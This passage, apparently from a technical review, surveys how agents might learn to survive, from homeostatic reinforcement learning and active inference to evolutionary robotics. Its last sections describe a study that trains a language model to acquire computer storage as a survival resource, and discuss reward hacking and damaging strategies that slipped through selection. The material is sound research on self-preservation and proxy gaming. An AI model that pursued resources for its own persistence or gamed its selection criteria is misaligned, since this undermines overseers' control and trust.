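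Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and two arms, one that wins 60% of the time and loses otherwise, and one with the opposite odds. If it splits its budget equally between them, it has a 13% chance of ruin. If it knew which arm was better, it would have a 1.7% chance, so most of the risk comes from not knowing which arm is better.

No policy is best for every set of arms, but Riou and colleagues proved that any policy with a lower chance of ruin than this cautious one for some sets of arms has a higher chance for others. Their final policy starts the same way. Once the budget has grown far beyond its original size, the policy divides up the larger sum and tries the abandoned arms again. If it avoids ruin, its average reward approaches that of the most profitable arm.

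Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, estimate the value of each arm by resampling the rewards it has already produced, with a penalty for the risk of ruin. Their policies outperformed earlier ones in simulations. But the approach depends on losses being small compared with the budget. Resampling can only reproduce losses the agent has already had, so an arm with a rare, ruinous loss will look safe until that loss occurs.

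## Which internal signals can teach an agent to survive?

An agent with only one life can still measure its own condition. Charge, temperature and stored food usually change well before they reach a fatal limit, so a robot can learn from a falling battery reading while it still has time to act. How much it learns depends on how its learning rule uses the reading.

### A machine that rewired itself

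Ashby's homeostat, finished in 1948, made simple use of such readings. He built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units, each with a magnet on top that could swing to either side, and wired them together so that each magnet's position affected the others. The essential variables were the magnets' deviations from the centre. Whenever a magnet swung past its limit, a switch changed some of the connections to a new random setting. The changes stopped once the machine reached a wiring that held all four magnets near the centre.

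This method needs no model of the surroundings, but it can be slow. If one wiring in ten is stable, random switching takes ten tries on average to find one, with a 12% chance of taking more than 20. If a larger machine had ten variables, each with an independent 50% chance of being stable under a new wiring, only one wiring in 1,024 would stabilize all ten.

Crossing the limit also did not harm the magnets. A robot that rewired itself only when its battery was empty would never get a second try, so the charge that triggers rewiring has to be well above empty. Even then, the robot learns nothing from its battery until the charge falls to that level. It could learn more from a signal that changes with every gain or loss of charge.

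### Reward from a shrinking need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built such a signal from an older idea in psychology. In the 1940s Clark Hull had proposed that animals act to reduce their drives. Keramati and Gutkin gave each essential variable hᵢ a preferred value hᵢ*, called its *set point*, and defined the drive as a distance from the set points:

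D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m).

H stands for all the variables together, and n and m are constants that determine the shape. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

In a simple example, stored food is the only variable, its set point is 5, and a meal adds 2 units. The drive is the distance from 5 if n = m, and the square of that distance if n = 4 and m = 2.

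| Food level before the meal | Distance from 5, before and after | Reward, plain distance | Reward, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, then 3 | +2 | +16 |
| 2 | 3, then 1 | +2 | +8 |
| 4 | 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0, then 2 | −2 | −4 |

The same meal is good at level 2 and bad at level 5. If a designer instead gave the agent a fixed reward for every meal, the agent would keep eating at any level.

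With the squared version, a meal is also worth more to a hungrier agent, and a second need can reduce the meal's value. At food level 2, the meal earns 8 if the agent has all the water it needs. If the agent is also 3 units short of water, the same meal earns only 3.7. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition between needs in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

The squared version also makes the agent avoid risk. At level 1, a certain gain of 2 units gives a reward of 12, while an equal chance of 0 or 4 units gives 8 on average. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this caution protects an animal from rare but life-threatening deviations. But it can also kill an animal. The hungry animal in the energy budget example has 4 units of energy and needs 10 by nightfall. If its set point is also 10, a certain 4 units gives a reward of 32, while an equal chance of 0 or 8 units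 gives 16 on average. An agent guided by this reward takes the certain 4 units and starves with a total of 8, although winning the gamble would have brought it to 12.

### Staying close to the set point

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its deviations from the set point as small as possible over time, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the rewards add up to

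Σ γᵗ [D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)] = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ D(Hₜ₊₁).

The agent can't change its starting drive, D(H₀), so it can raise the total only by lowering its future drives.

If γ is 1, the last term vanishes and the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. Suppose an agent goes from level 2 to level 5, either directly or by way of level 1. With plain distance and γ = 1, both routes earn 3 in total, so the agent has no reason to avoid a detour, even one that brings it close to starvation. With γ = 0.9, the direct route still earns 3, but the detour earns only −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6.

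A small drive doesn't always mean that the agent is safe. If the battery robot's set point is a full charge, its drive is 0 when it is fully charged at distance 3 from the dock, even though it is already doomed. The warning has to come from the value the robot learns for that state, which reflects its drives in later states.

An agent can learn to act before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after the same cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up at the cue led to smaller temperature deviations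 later.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an agent that began with no knowledge of which states were dangerous. It started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit either way at each step. Moving away increased the drive, which made the same move less likely the next time. None of 100,000 such agents went further than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps.

As with Heim and colleagues' learner, this works only if danger increases gradually. The agents here can also undo each step with the next. Even so, at least one of them would have died if there had been a fatal limit at 50 units.

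The signal can also mislead the agent. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates from taste how much a meal will reduce its drive. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, and why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding. When Keramati and Gutkin added a reward bonus for very tasty food, their simulated agent ate more and its internal state settled above the set point.

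### From drive to the chance of survival

A designer still has to decide how bad each distance from a set point is. Yoshida derived the answer from the chance of survival. The probability that an agent survives a whole sequence of states is the product of its chances at each step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and reinforcement learning already maximises sums. The reward for being in state s is therefore

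r(s) = log P(alive at the next step | s).

In Yoshida's simulation, where the safest battery level E is 60, this equals −(E − 60)²/1000, a squared drive with its set point at 60. Eating poison halves the chance of survival at that step, which subtracts a further 0.69, about as much as being 26 points away from the safest battery level.

This reward leads to the correct choice in the hungry animal example. Suppose the animal's chance of surviving the night is 99% with at least 10 units and 1% with fewer. The certain meal then earns −4.6 and the gamble earns −2.3 on average, so the agent gambles.

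Maximising these rewards is still not exactly the same as maximising the chance of survival. Yoshida showed that maximising their expected sum raises a lower bound on the log of the survival probability, but the agent with the best bound may not be the one most likely to survive. Suppose one action leads to a state with a 50% chance of survival, and another leads with equal probability to a state with a 99% or a 10% chance. The second action gives the better overall chance of survival, 54.5%, but its average reward is lower, at −1.16 compared with −0.69 for the first. The agent therefore picks the first action, which is too cautious in this case.

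The rewards are also never positive. The derivation sums them over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent would have died before the end. If the sum instead stopped at death, the agent could gain by dying early, as AIXI does when its rewards are all negative.

Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid containing food, which added 5 points to the agent's battery, and poison. The battery lost 1 point per step, and the agent did not know at first which object was which. An agent that acted at random could not live longer than 25 steps. The learning agent lived much longer, held its battery near 60 and typically ate no poison, although it never received a positive reward for food. But it learned over thousands of lives, since each death started a new episode.

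### A body that never stands still

In Keramati and Gutkin's original theory, the agent's internal state changes only when the agent acts, whereas real bodies use up their stores even at rest. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that the theory's agent has to reach its set point only once and can then do nothing forever.

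Their version lets the internal state drift continuously, and the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling. If V is the total discounted reward and J is the total discounted drive, then

V = D + ln(γ) J.

Since ln(γ) is negative, the agent maximises V by minimising J, just as in the step-by-step theory.

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava et al., 2024) tested the idea in a simulated square that held two hidden resources, with set points of 1 and 2. The agent knew its drive from the start but had to learn how its body worked and where the resources were. It also became tired and sometimes had to rest. After 6,000 steps it was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the set point for the second. Its behaviour levelled off by about 14,000 steps.

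Early in the run, the agent's stores fell below zero, which the paper calls a shock state. The simulation continued, but a real body would probably have died at that point. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can learn to regulate itself, but not that it can survive while learning.

### Larger networks and "mortal agents"

Later experiments combined homeostatic rewards with deep neural networks. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, report that simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies without any reward for moving, because they had to reach food to regulate themselves. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yoshida's group, whose reward combined drive reduction with a penalty for movement. A simple reward for catching food did not make the agents regulate their stores. *Modeling long-term nutritional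 behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating over longer periods.

Horibe and Yoshida (2024) hypothesize in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* that an agent trained only to maintain itself could develop curiosity and a *world model*, an internal representation of how its surroundings behave, without a designer adding either. They would give the agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Other researchers had found that recurrent networks trained across many tasks can behave as if they plan with a model, even though nobody built one in. Horibe and Yoshida report no experiment of their own.

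*Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (Cho, Lee and Yoon, 2021) provides some small-scale evidence for part of it. The agent's only reward was 1 for every step it stayed alive. At each step it saw a handwritten digit that stood for a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and it could run, eat or stay where it was. It saw its hunger and sickness levels only at the start of each life, although either could kill it.

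The trained network had learned to sort the images and track the agent's hidden hunger and sickness levels. A simple classifier, given the network's four-number summary of each image, identified what the digit stood for in 93.6% of new images. The outputs of the recurrent part had correlations of 0.98 and 0.95 with the true hunger and sickness levels. An agent that could always see both levels lived for about 40 steps, one that never received them lived for fewer than 20, and the one that had to track them itself lived for nearly 40.

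A survival reward can lead an agent to form an internal estimate of things it can't see, at least when the estimate helps it survive longer. Cho and colleagues did not test for curiosity. Not every surviving agent needs a world model. For example, a battery-powered robot that always waits at a powered dock can run indefinitely without any memory.

### Expecting to be alive

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, replaces rewards with expectations. The designer gives the agent a probability distribution p(o) that assigns high probabilities to the observations a healthy agent would make. The agent then tries to avoid *surprise*, defined as −ln p(o). If the probability is 0.9 for feeling fed and 0.1 for feeling hungry, the surprise is 0.11 when the agent feels fed and 2.30 when it feels hungry.

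When an agent of this kind plans, it scores each policy by its *expected free energy*:

G = −E[ln p(o)] − expected information gain.

An active inference agent picks policies with low expected free energy. The first term of this score favours observations the agent prefers, and the second favours observations that would reduce its uncertainty. Keramati and Gutkin point out that if the probability p of an internal state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, then surprise equals drive apart from a constant. The main practical difference from a homeostatic reward is therefore the information term, which can lead the agent to look for food before it is hungry.

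In *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, Ovalle and Lucas (2020) let the agent learn its expectations from a signal of its own continuity, which they separated from its observations of the world. They used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls unless it flaps and must steer through gaps between pipes. The agent observed the positions of the bird and the pipes but never received the game's points. Its continuity signal was a number v, which was 1 while the agent was in the game and 0 when it was not.

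The agent kept a running estimate, θ, of how often v had been 1. An untrained bird survives for roughly 19 to 62 steps, so most of its readings are 1 and the agent comes to expect more of them. If θ is 0.95, the surprise is 0.05 for a reading of 1 and 3.0 for a reading of 0. The agent learned to associate what it saw and did with these readings, and as it got better at surviving, its preference for 1 grew stronger.

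The agent came to prefer v = 1 because it was alive, and so read 1, for most of its early readings. Nothing marked 1 as good in advance, and the same formula would have led the agent to prefer 0 if 0 had been the more common reading. Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that their method depends on this favourable start.

### The dark room

A familiar criticism of active inference, the "dark room" objection, is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that an agent that expects to be fed will find the room more and more surprising as it gets hungry.

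The reply to the dark-room problem works only if the room fails to meet the agent's needs. Flappy Bird has no dark room, because a bird that does nothing falls and the pipes keep coming. The battery robot's dock is a dark room, and once the robot knows that the dock always has power, it has nothing more to learn there. Homeostatic rewards and Yoshida's survival reward also give it no reason to leave. As in viability theory, a designer who wants the robot to do anything else therefore has to add another goal.

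Agents can also be too passive when their surroundings don't supply what they need. Khan and Lowe (2024), in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, simulated an agent with two needs, energy and company, each with a set point of 0.7. Both levels fell by 0.03 per step, and the agent died if its energy reached 0. Food appeared on 20% of steps, and a meal added 0.4. Exploring guaranteed food and company on the next step, but their basic agent never explored. It ate only when it was strongly convinced it was hungry, and survived for an average of 41% of the 300 steps.

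They then added a simulated stress hormone, modelled on cortisol. Its level rose when observations became more surprising and when the agent was undecided about what to do. The hormone adjusted the energy set point and, in one version, also affected how fast the agent learned.

| Agent | Share of the 300 steps spent alive |
|---|---|
| Fixed set point, no learning | 41% |
| Fixed set point, learning | 68% |
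| Set point adjusted by stress, no learning | 89% |
| Set point and learning rate adjusted by stress | 96% |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. Khan and Lowe excluded runs in which food or company appeared fewer than twice in the first 50 steps, which removed some of the harshest conditions. The hormone had no harmful long-term effects, unlike prolonged stress in animals.

In the third version, the average set point rose from 0.70 to 0.81, so the agent aimed to keep larger reserves. Khan and Lowe did not test an agent with a fixed set point of 0.81, so some of the improvement may come from the larger reserves rather than from the stress signal adjusting them at the right time.

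### Which signal to attend to

An agent with several needs may not be able to measure them all accurately. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave an active inference agent four internal sensors and a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among them. Three sensors measured hunger, thirst and suffocation, and the fourth gave a constant signal as a control. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles. It had to survive for 60 steps, and it died if it ran out of food or water.

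One version of the agent read every sensor with 65% accuracy. Another read the need it believed was most urgent with 90% accuracy and each of the others with 57%. Across 11 layouts, the agent survived 19.9% of trials with equal accuracy and 41.4% when it attended to the most urgent need. An agent that attended to the least urgent need did worse than one with equal accuracy, so uneven attention helps only if it favors the right need. A planner that knew the true rules survived about 66% of trials, and no agent survived in some layouts.

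Much of the benefit came from using the sharper readings in planning. When Grimbly and colleagues let the agent use them to estimate its condition but not to evaluate its plans, survival fell by 20 percentage points in a test on easier layouts. Switching attention helped most when hunger and thirst alternated as the most urgent need, where it beat constant attention to hunger by 23.5 points. On easy layouts, where hunger dominated, the two did equally well.

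The rule assumes that the agent's beliefs about its body are roughly right. An agent that misjudged its most urgent need would sharpen the wrong sensor, but Grimbly and colleagues did not test this. They also switched off the part of the planning score that rewards gathering information about the state. Their result is therefore about how to sense a need, and a homeostatic reward might benefit in the same way.

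### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future state. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that can pass from the agent's actions to that state. If nothing is random, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps.

The battery robot's empowerment depends heavily on the number of steps considered. In one step, a fully charged robot can reach two states from either the dock or distance 3, so the safe robot and the doomed one both have 1 bit of empowerment. Over three steps, the robot at the dock can reach six states and has 2.6 bits, while the robot at distance 3 can reach only one state, death, and has 0 bits.

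*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) uses empowerment to design an agent that protects itself without reward. The agent has a simulated physiology with absorbing death states. It predicts how each plan would change its internal and external states, and picks the goals that would increase its empowerment most. This leads it to avoid death, because a dead agent can no longer influence anything.

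Maximising empowerment promotes survival only as a by-product, and the two goals can conflict. A robot locked to a powered dock would survive indefinitely but have 0 bits of empowerment, the same as a dead robot. An agent that maximised empowerment might therefore accept some risk of death to escape.

### Who chooses the set points?

All these methods require the designer to specify something. Horibe and Yoshida complain that researchers who try to give agents their own motives usually write those motives in by hand, such as "novelty is good". A critic can make the same complaint about a set point of 5 or a preference for feeling fed.

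*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. It also describes a vulnerable body as one that becomes harder to look after as its condition gets worse. The body does limit the designer's choices, since a robot's motor fails above a certain temperature. But the designer must still choose a set point within that limit and decide how much a degree of heat should count against a unit of charge.

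Yoshida's survival reward answers both questions if someone knows the chance of survival in each state. *Interoceptive machine framework*, a 2026 review of AI designs inspired by the body's internal senses, similarly allows a "homeostatic probability" to stand for survival or well-being. An engineer could estimate these chances from the failures of many similar robots.

Other methods require the designer to make a different choice. Khan and Lowe chose the starting value of their agent's set point and the rule the agent uses to adjust it. Ovalle and Lucas chose the signal from which their agent learns what to prefer. Ringstrom's agent has no reward, but its preferences still depend on the physiology he gave it.

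In animals, no designer had to choose these signals. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the shape of the drive as parameters that evolution adjusts, and Yoshida suggests that evolution may also supply the survival chances. If so, the signals that later generations are born with would have been shaped by deaths, even though individuals can't learn from their own.

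## Can selection teach survival without a reward?

Deaths can change a population even when no individual learns from them. If some behaviours keep agents running longer, and new agents resemble the ones still running, those behaviours become more common. This process, *differential persistence*, works even if no agent receives a reward, measures its own condition or has any way to represent death.

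Suppose each robot in a large group runs one of two programs, and program A lasts twenty times as long on average as program B. When a program expires, its robot copies one picked at random from those still running. If a fraction x of the robots run A, and B programs expire at random at rate d, then

dx/dt = 0.95 d x(1 − x).

Program A rises from 1% of the group to 99% in about ten average lifetimes of B, although nobody has scored or compared the two programs. This happens because B dies more often and the replacements come from the survivors.

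Copying alone can never produce a program better than the best one in the original group. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives three conditions under which improvements can build on each other. A system's features must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as the states shortly before it, a condition he calls memory. His example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Finding the right combination by spinning every wheel at random once per second would take about 10²⁵ years, but it would take only about ten minutes if each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter. The lock is a single object that never reproduces, so Arthur concludes that this kind of selection needs neither a population nor offspring.

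Without new variation, selection can only filter what already exists. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) describes a game in which players roll many dice once, then remove all the ones, then all the twos, and so on. With ten-sided dice, the average of the remaining dice rises from 5.5 to 10, although no die has changed. Likewise, if half of a batch of robots fail in their first month, the rest may be better at surviving, but none of them has learned anything.

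New variation and unequal lifetimes can be enough to produce selection. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) reports a simulation that keeps forming patterns at random and removing expired ones. The patterns stayed diverse when they all had the same lifetime, but a small set of long-lived patterns came to dominate when lifetimes differed. This happened even though the program had no fitness function and did not copy patterns from a template.

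### Robots that evolved to recharge

Evolutionary robotics uses artificial evolution to design robot controllers. Researchers normally start with random controllers, score each one with a *fitness function*, and breed the next generation mainly from the highest scorers. Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, asked whether a robot would learn to recharge if its fitness function did not include a term for charging.

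Their robot was 55 millimetres across and lived in a small arena with a lamp in one corner. A black patch on the floor under the lamp instantly refilled its simulated battery, which otherwise lasted 50 steps. At each step the robot earned

V(1 − i),

where V was the speed of its wheels and i was the strongest reading from its proximity sensors, which rose near walls. It earned nothing while on the black patch. The experimenters ended each test after 150 steps, so a robot that recharged had up to 100 extra steps in which to earn.

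After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot stayed away from the charger until its battery was nearly empty, then drove straight there and arrived with about 2% of its charge left. Its controller had evolved to recharge because a longer life brought a higher score, much as a robot that collects cans has to stay charged to collect them.

In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano then moved the lamp to another corner and left the charger where it was. The evolved robot drove to the lamp and searched around it until its battery ran out. When evolution continued with the lamp in its new place, performance returned to its original level within 20 generations in all three layouts. Recovery was fastest with the lamp in the corner opposite the charger, perhaps because the robot only had to reverse its existing response to light.

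Floreano attributes the quick recovery to variation that remained in the population. Some controllers that had been mediocre in the old arena did better in the new one. After 80 more generations, he put the lamp back. The best robots coped, but the population's average no longer improved, probably because evolution had removed much of the variation by then.

### Evolution on working robots

In those experiments, a workstation scored the controllers one at a time. In *embodied evolution*, by contrast, no central authority chooses the parents, controllers change while the robots are in operation, and several robots evolve at the same time in the same environment. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) defines the method by these three features. Robots pass controllers to one another when they meet. A new controller takes over the robot wherever the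 last one left it, which may be a bad place to start.

A controller spreads when robots meet, so its behaviour affects how many copies it leaves, whatever its score. The designer's task can conflict with survival, for example by taking the robots into danger or using up the energy they need.

In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues removed the score. Each robot constantly broadcasts its controller's parameters to nearby robots. After 400 steps it deletes its own controller, picks one at random from those it has received, and runs a slightly mutated copy. A robot that has received none stops and waits for another robot to pass.

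They simulated 100 such robots for 75 generations in a world where energy didn't matter. Then they switched abruptly to a world where every step used energy and a robot without food stopped and could no longer spread its controller. The number of active robots fell and then recovered, though the population died out in 3 of 100 runs. The surviving controllers gathered only about as much energy as they used, possibly because spending more time on food would have left less time for meeting other robots.

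A further test shows how the need to meet can shape behaviour. The robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" that gave them no energy or other direct benefit. In 59% of the classified runs, the population settled on gathering at the sun, and in 8% on the side opposite it. Either place works as a meeting point if the other robots use it too. The sun only helped the robots' controllers spread, though an observer might easily conclude that it kept the robots alive.

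This kind of selection therefore favours whatever keeps controllers in use, which may or may not keep a robot's body working. In the energy experiment, the simulation recharged any robot that ran out of energy, so only its controller was lost.

### A dish with a life clock

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) used differential persistence to study whether a useful drive could arise in a system too simple to reason. His simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish with two short-range sources, one of which holds food. A third signal, which can be sensed from further away, marks an estimate of where the food is. A weak built-in force pushes the body towards that estimate, and the evolving controller adds its own force. In the worlds that require sensing, the controller is a twenty-parameter linear formula that turns sensor readings into movement.

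Each controller has an internal clock that counts down its life, and the clock runs 20 times slower near food. A controller that spends half its time near food lasts 1.9 times as long as one that never finds food, and one that spends 90% of its time there lasts 6.9 times as long. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the body, which keeps its position and speed. The controller can't observe its clock and receives no reward, score or instruction to approach food.

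Shkolnikov ran each condition with three random seeds. Each run had 2,048 parallel lineages and lasted 100 controller lifetimes. His main measure is *occupancy*, the share of time the population spends in the region near food, averaged over the last twenty lifetimes.

In World 1, the built-in force already brought the body close to the food. Selection favoured a nearly constant backward push rather than the sensor-based steering Shkolnikov had expected. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped updating, so the push acted in a fixed direction across the dish. Together with the built-in force, it held the body just inside the food region.

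He confirmed this by replacing the evolved controller with a constant force that took no input from sensors, position or a clock, and found that this reproduced the gain. A sensor-based controller he built by hand did better than the constant force, so selection had not produced the best available behaviour.

Shkolnikov then designed World 2 so that a constant push would no longer be enough. The food could move while the estimate of its position stayed out of date. Selection produced a controller that used the short-range direction of the food and the body's own motion. When he removed the food-direction input, performance fell sharply.

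World 3 began with these successful controllers. Halfway through the run, he swapped left and right in the food signal, so the learned response steered the body away from food. He let some populations keep mutating and froze others. In a separate test, he left the signals unchanged and moved the food to the other source.

| Condition | Occupancy |
|---|---|
| World 2, before selection | 0.034 |
| World 2, best constant push | 0.405 |
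| World 2, hand-built sensing controller | 0.674 |
| World 2, after selection | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 |
| Signal reversed, frozen population | Below 0.01 |
| Signal reversed, adapting population | Above 0.405 in all three runs |
| Food moved to other source, frozen population | 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 |
| Food moved to other source, adapting population | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 |

Populations in which lifetime didn't depend on food stayed below 0.405 in World 2, so mutation alone doesn't explain the gain. In World 3, the typical response to the food signal changed sign as the new controllers spread. Recovery was less reliable when Shkolnikov fixed the size of mutations instead of letting it evolve. All three populations stayed near zero with one fixed size, and they reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048 with another.

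The existing controllers usually kept working without adaptation when he made smaller changes, such as altering the strength of the motors or the size of the food region.

### Unconditional push, conditional steering

The three worlds can also be used to test unconditional behaviours, which help in every environmental state, against conditional ones, which help only in some. This report adds that interpretation to Shkolnikov's, which doesn't use the distinction.

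The push in World 1 is close to an unconditional action. The controller applies it wherever the food is, without observing anything, and it raises occupancy. But Shkolnikov measured an average, which can't show that the push helps in every state. The push also relies on the built-in force, which uses information about the food. The safest conclusion is that one constant action was good enough for the mixture of situations in World 1, as sheltering was in the calm-and-storm example.

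Turning left helps only when the food is on the left, so the right way to steer depends on where the food is. World 2 added situations where the constant push failed. The best constant push then reached only 0.405, while the selected controllers reached at least 0.684.

After the signal was reversed in World 3, frozen controllers that steered by it did far worse than a constant push would have, because the reversal doesn't affect a push that uses no sensor.

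World 1 also fits the argument that unconditional actions are easier to learn, because selection produced the constant push even though a better controller that used sensing existed. But one world is weak evidence, and a proper test would measure how long each kind of behaviour takes to spread in the same world.

### Populations adapt, controllers do not

The 2,048 lineages in a run share a world, a set of starting controllers and a stream of random numbers. Shkolnikov therefore counts each run as one observation, which gives him three per condition. Three runs are enough to show that the mechanism can work, but not to estimate how often it does. He also used only one simulated body and one kind of food, and World 2 failed two of his five checks on whether evolution could easily make progress from the starting controllers.

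No individual controller learned anything. After the reversal, each one kept steering by its faulty rule until it expired, and the population recovered because some mutated copies steered differently. Shkolnikov states that the experiment does not establish self-preservation by an individual.

The bodies in the dish also can't die. Populations passed through a period of very low occupancy after the reversal, and the only consequence was a faster turnover of controllers. A real robot that spent less than 1% of its time near its charger would soon run out of power, leaving no working body for a better controller to take over. Unless something else keeps the bodies running, teaching survival by selection therefore requires many bodies and loses a lot of them.

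### A language model and its storage

*Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The paper treats computer storage as the resource the model needs to survive, because more storage can hold more backup copies of a model or its training data.

The model worked in simulated computer systems. In each run it explored the system, listed strategies for gaining storage, and wrote code to carry one out. If the code failed, the model had three attempts to correct it. The software measured the change in available storage. If storage had increased, every step of that run went into the training data with equal credit. Otherwise the run was discarded.

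Each round produced 4,500 examples, and the researchers added 500 general programming examples so that the model would keep its other skills. They fine-tuned the original model on the collected data and used the result to produce the next round. Three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, followed the same procedure up to version 5. After that, Terese learned from all earlier data, Miri from the three latest datasets, and Katalin from the three datasets of its best-performing versions.

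The researchers also tested every version in three sets of 100 runs that were not used for training. The table gives the average share of total storage that each version freed in these tests.

| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Terese and Miri clearly improved, and some of the gain carried over to a different operating system. On that system, the original model freed 3.6% of the storage, Terese's version 13 freed 15.7%, and Miri's freed 8.2%. Scores on a standard programming test fell by only two to four percentage points.

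Dodgson and colleagues consider Miri the breakthrough because it improved without an ever-growing dataset, and they describe its improvement as indefinite. The separate tests support that description less strongly than the runs that produced Miri's training data. From version 8 to version 13, the percentage Miri freed rose from 8.7% to 9.0% in the tests and from 8.9% to 12.0% in the training-data runs.

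Comparing the lineages is also difficult. Terese was already 6.6 points ahead of Miri at version 5, before their training differed, and 7.6 points ahead at version 13. With one lineage per method, chance could account for most of the gap.

Katalin rose to 11.6% at version 10, then fell to 5.8% at version 12. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that its training data mixed incompatible strategies that had each worked well in different circumstances. This evidence again comes from a single lineage.

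### Does selection rule out reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real aim, without achieving that aim. Dodgson and colleagues claim that their design makes reward hacking unstable and optimising a proxy impossible. They argue that the agent's score and its means of survival are the same thing. A strategy that exploited the score without helping the agent persist would therefore use up the storage its future depends on and eliminate itself.

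World 1 is a useful test of this argument because Shkolnikov's controllers had no reward to hack. Their constant push really did keep the body near the food, and they lasted longer, but the designer had wanted them to steer. When selection depends directly on persistence, a controller can't be selected without persisting, but it can still persist in a way the designer didn't want. An operator who finds that a robot has learned an unintended trick has much the same problem whether a reward or a life clock produced it.

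The storage experiment also left a gap between the score and persistence, because no model's continued existence depended on how much storage it freed. Katalin's version 12 freed little more than half as much as version 11, and the lineage still went on to version 13. Only examples in a training set were kept or discarded, and the sole criterion for keeping one was that storage had increased. Storage was therefore a proxy for survival, though a more concrete one than a written test score.

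Harmful strategies could also survive selection, because the software replaced any simulated system that a model had damaged so badly it no longer worked. A run that freed storage but ruined the system could still count as a success, and its steps could be used to train the next version. Dodgson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule evaluates a strategy only by how it works in the present environment, and that nothing explicitly selects for strategies that keep working later.

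The models also began, without being asked to, to write code that failed at the first attempt. Terese's code worked first time in 55% of cases at version 3, but never from version 6 onwards in the runs that produced training data. Over the same period, the share of its code that eventually ran stayed high, reaching 94% at version 10. Dodgson and colleagues believe that the models learned to write failing code on purpose because the error messages gave them information.

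The data collection method suggests a simpler explanation. A successful run with no errors adds three examples to the training data, while one that needed corrections adds more, including its failed first attempts. Training on these examples could teach a model to fail first even if it learned nothing useful from the errors. Leaving the failed attempts out of the training data would help separate the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, the models were adapting to a quirk of the selection rule, which is very close to reward hacking.

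### Is selection a hidden objective?

Selection amounts to an objective at the level of the population. Shkolnikov concedes that differential persistence "supplies a fitness criterion" there, and Bredeche, Montanier and their co-authors refer to an "implicit fitness function hidden in the environment". In the example of the two robot programs, a designer who scored programs by how long they lasted would favour the same one as selection. People also chose the conditions that made some behaviours last. Shkolnikov decided that food would slow the clock, and when he moved the food, the adapting populations followed it.

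Describing a process as selection doesn't show that it lacks an explicit objective either. Arthur argues that the usual way of training neural networks meets his three conditions. Training changes a network's parameters a lot when its errors are large and only slightly when they are small, so parameter settings with small errors last longer. The designer writes the formula that measures these errors. Arthur admits that the formula guides the changes, so they aren't purely random, and compares this guidance to selective breeding.

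A homeostatic learner receives a reward after each step and can change its behaviour during its life, whereas Shkolnikov's controller receives no reward and keeps the same twenty parameters until it expires. The controller's behaviour prolongs its life, but it has no drive that an engineer could turn down and no representation of survival as a goal. To change what a population of these controllers does, an engineer has to change which behaviours last or replace the controllers directly.

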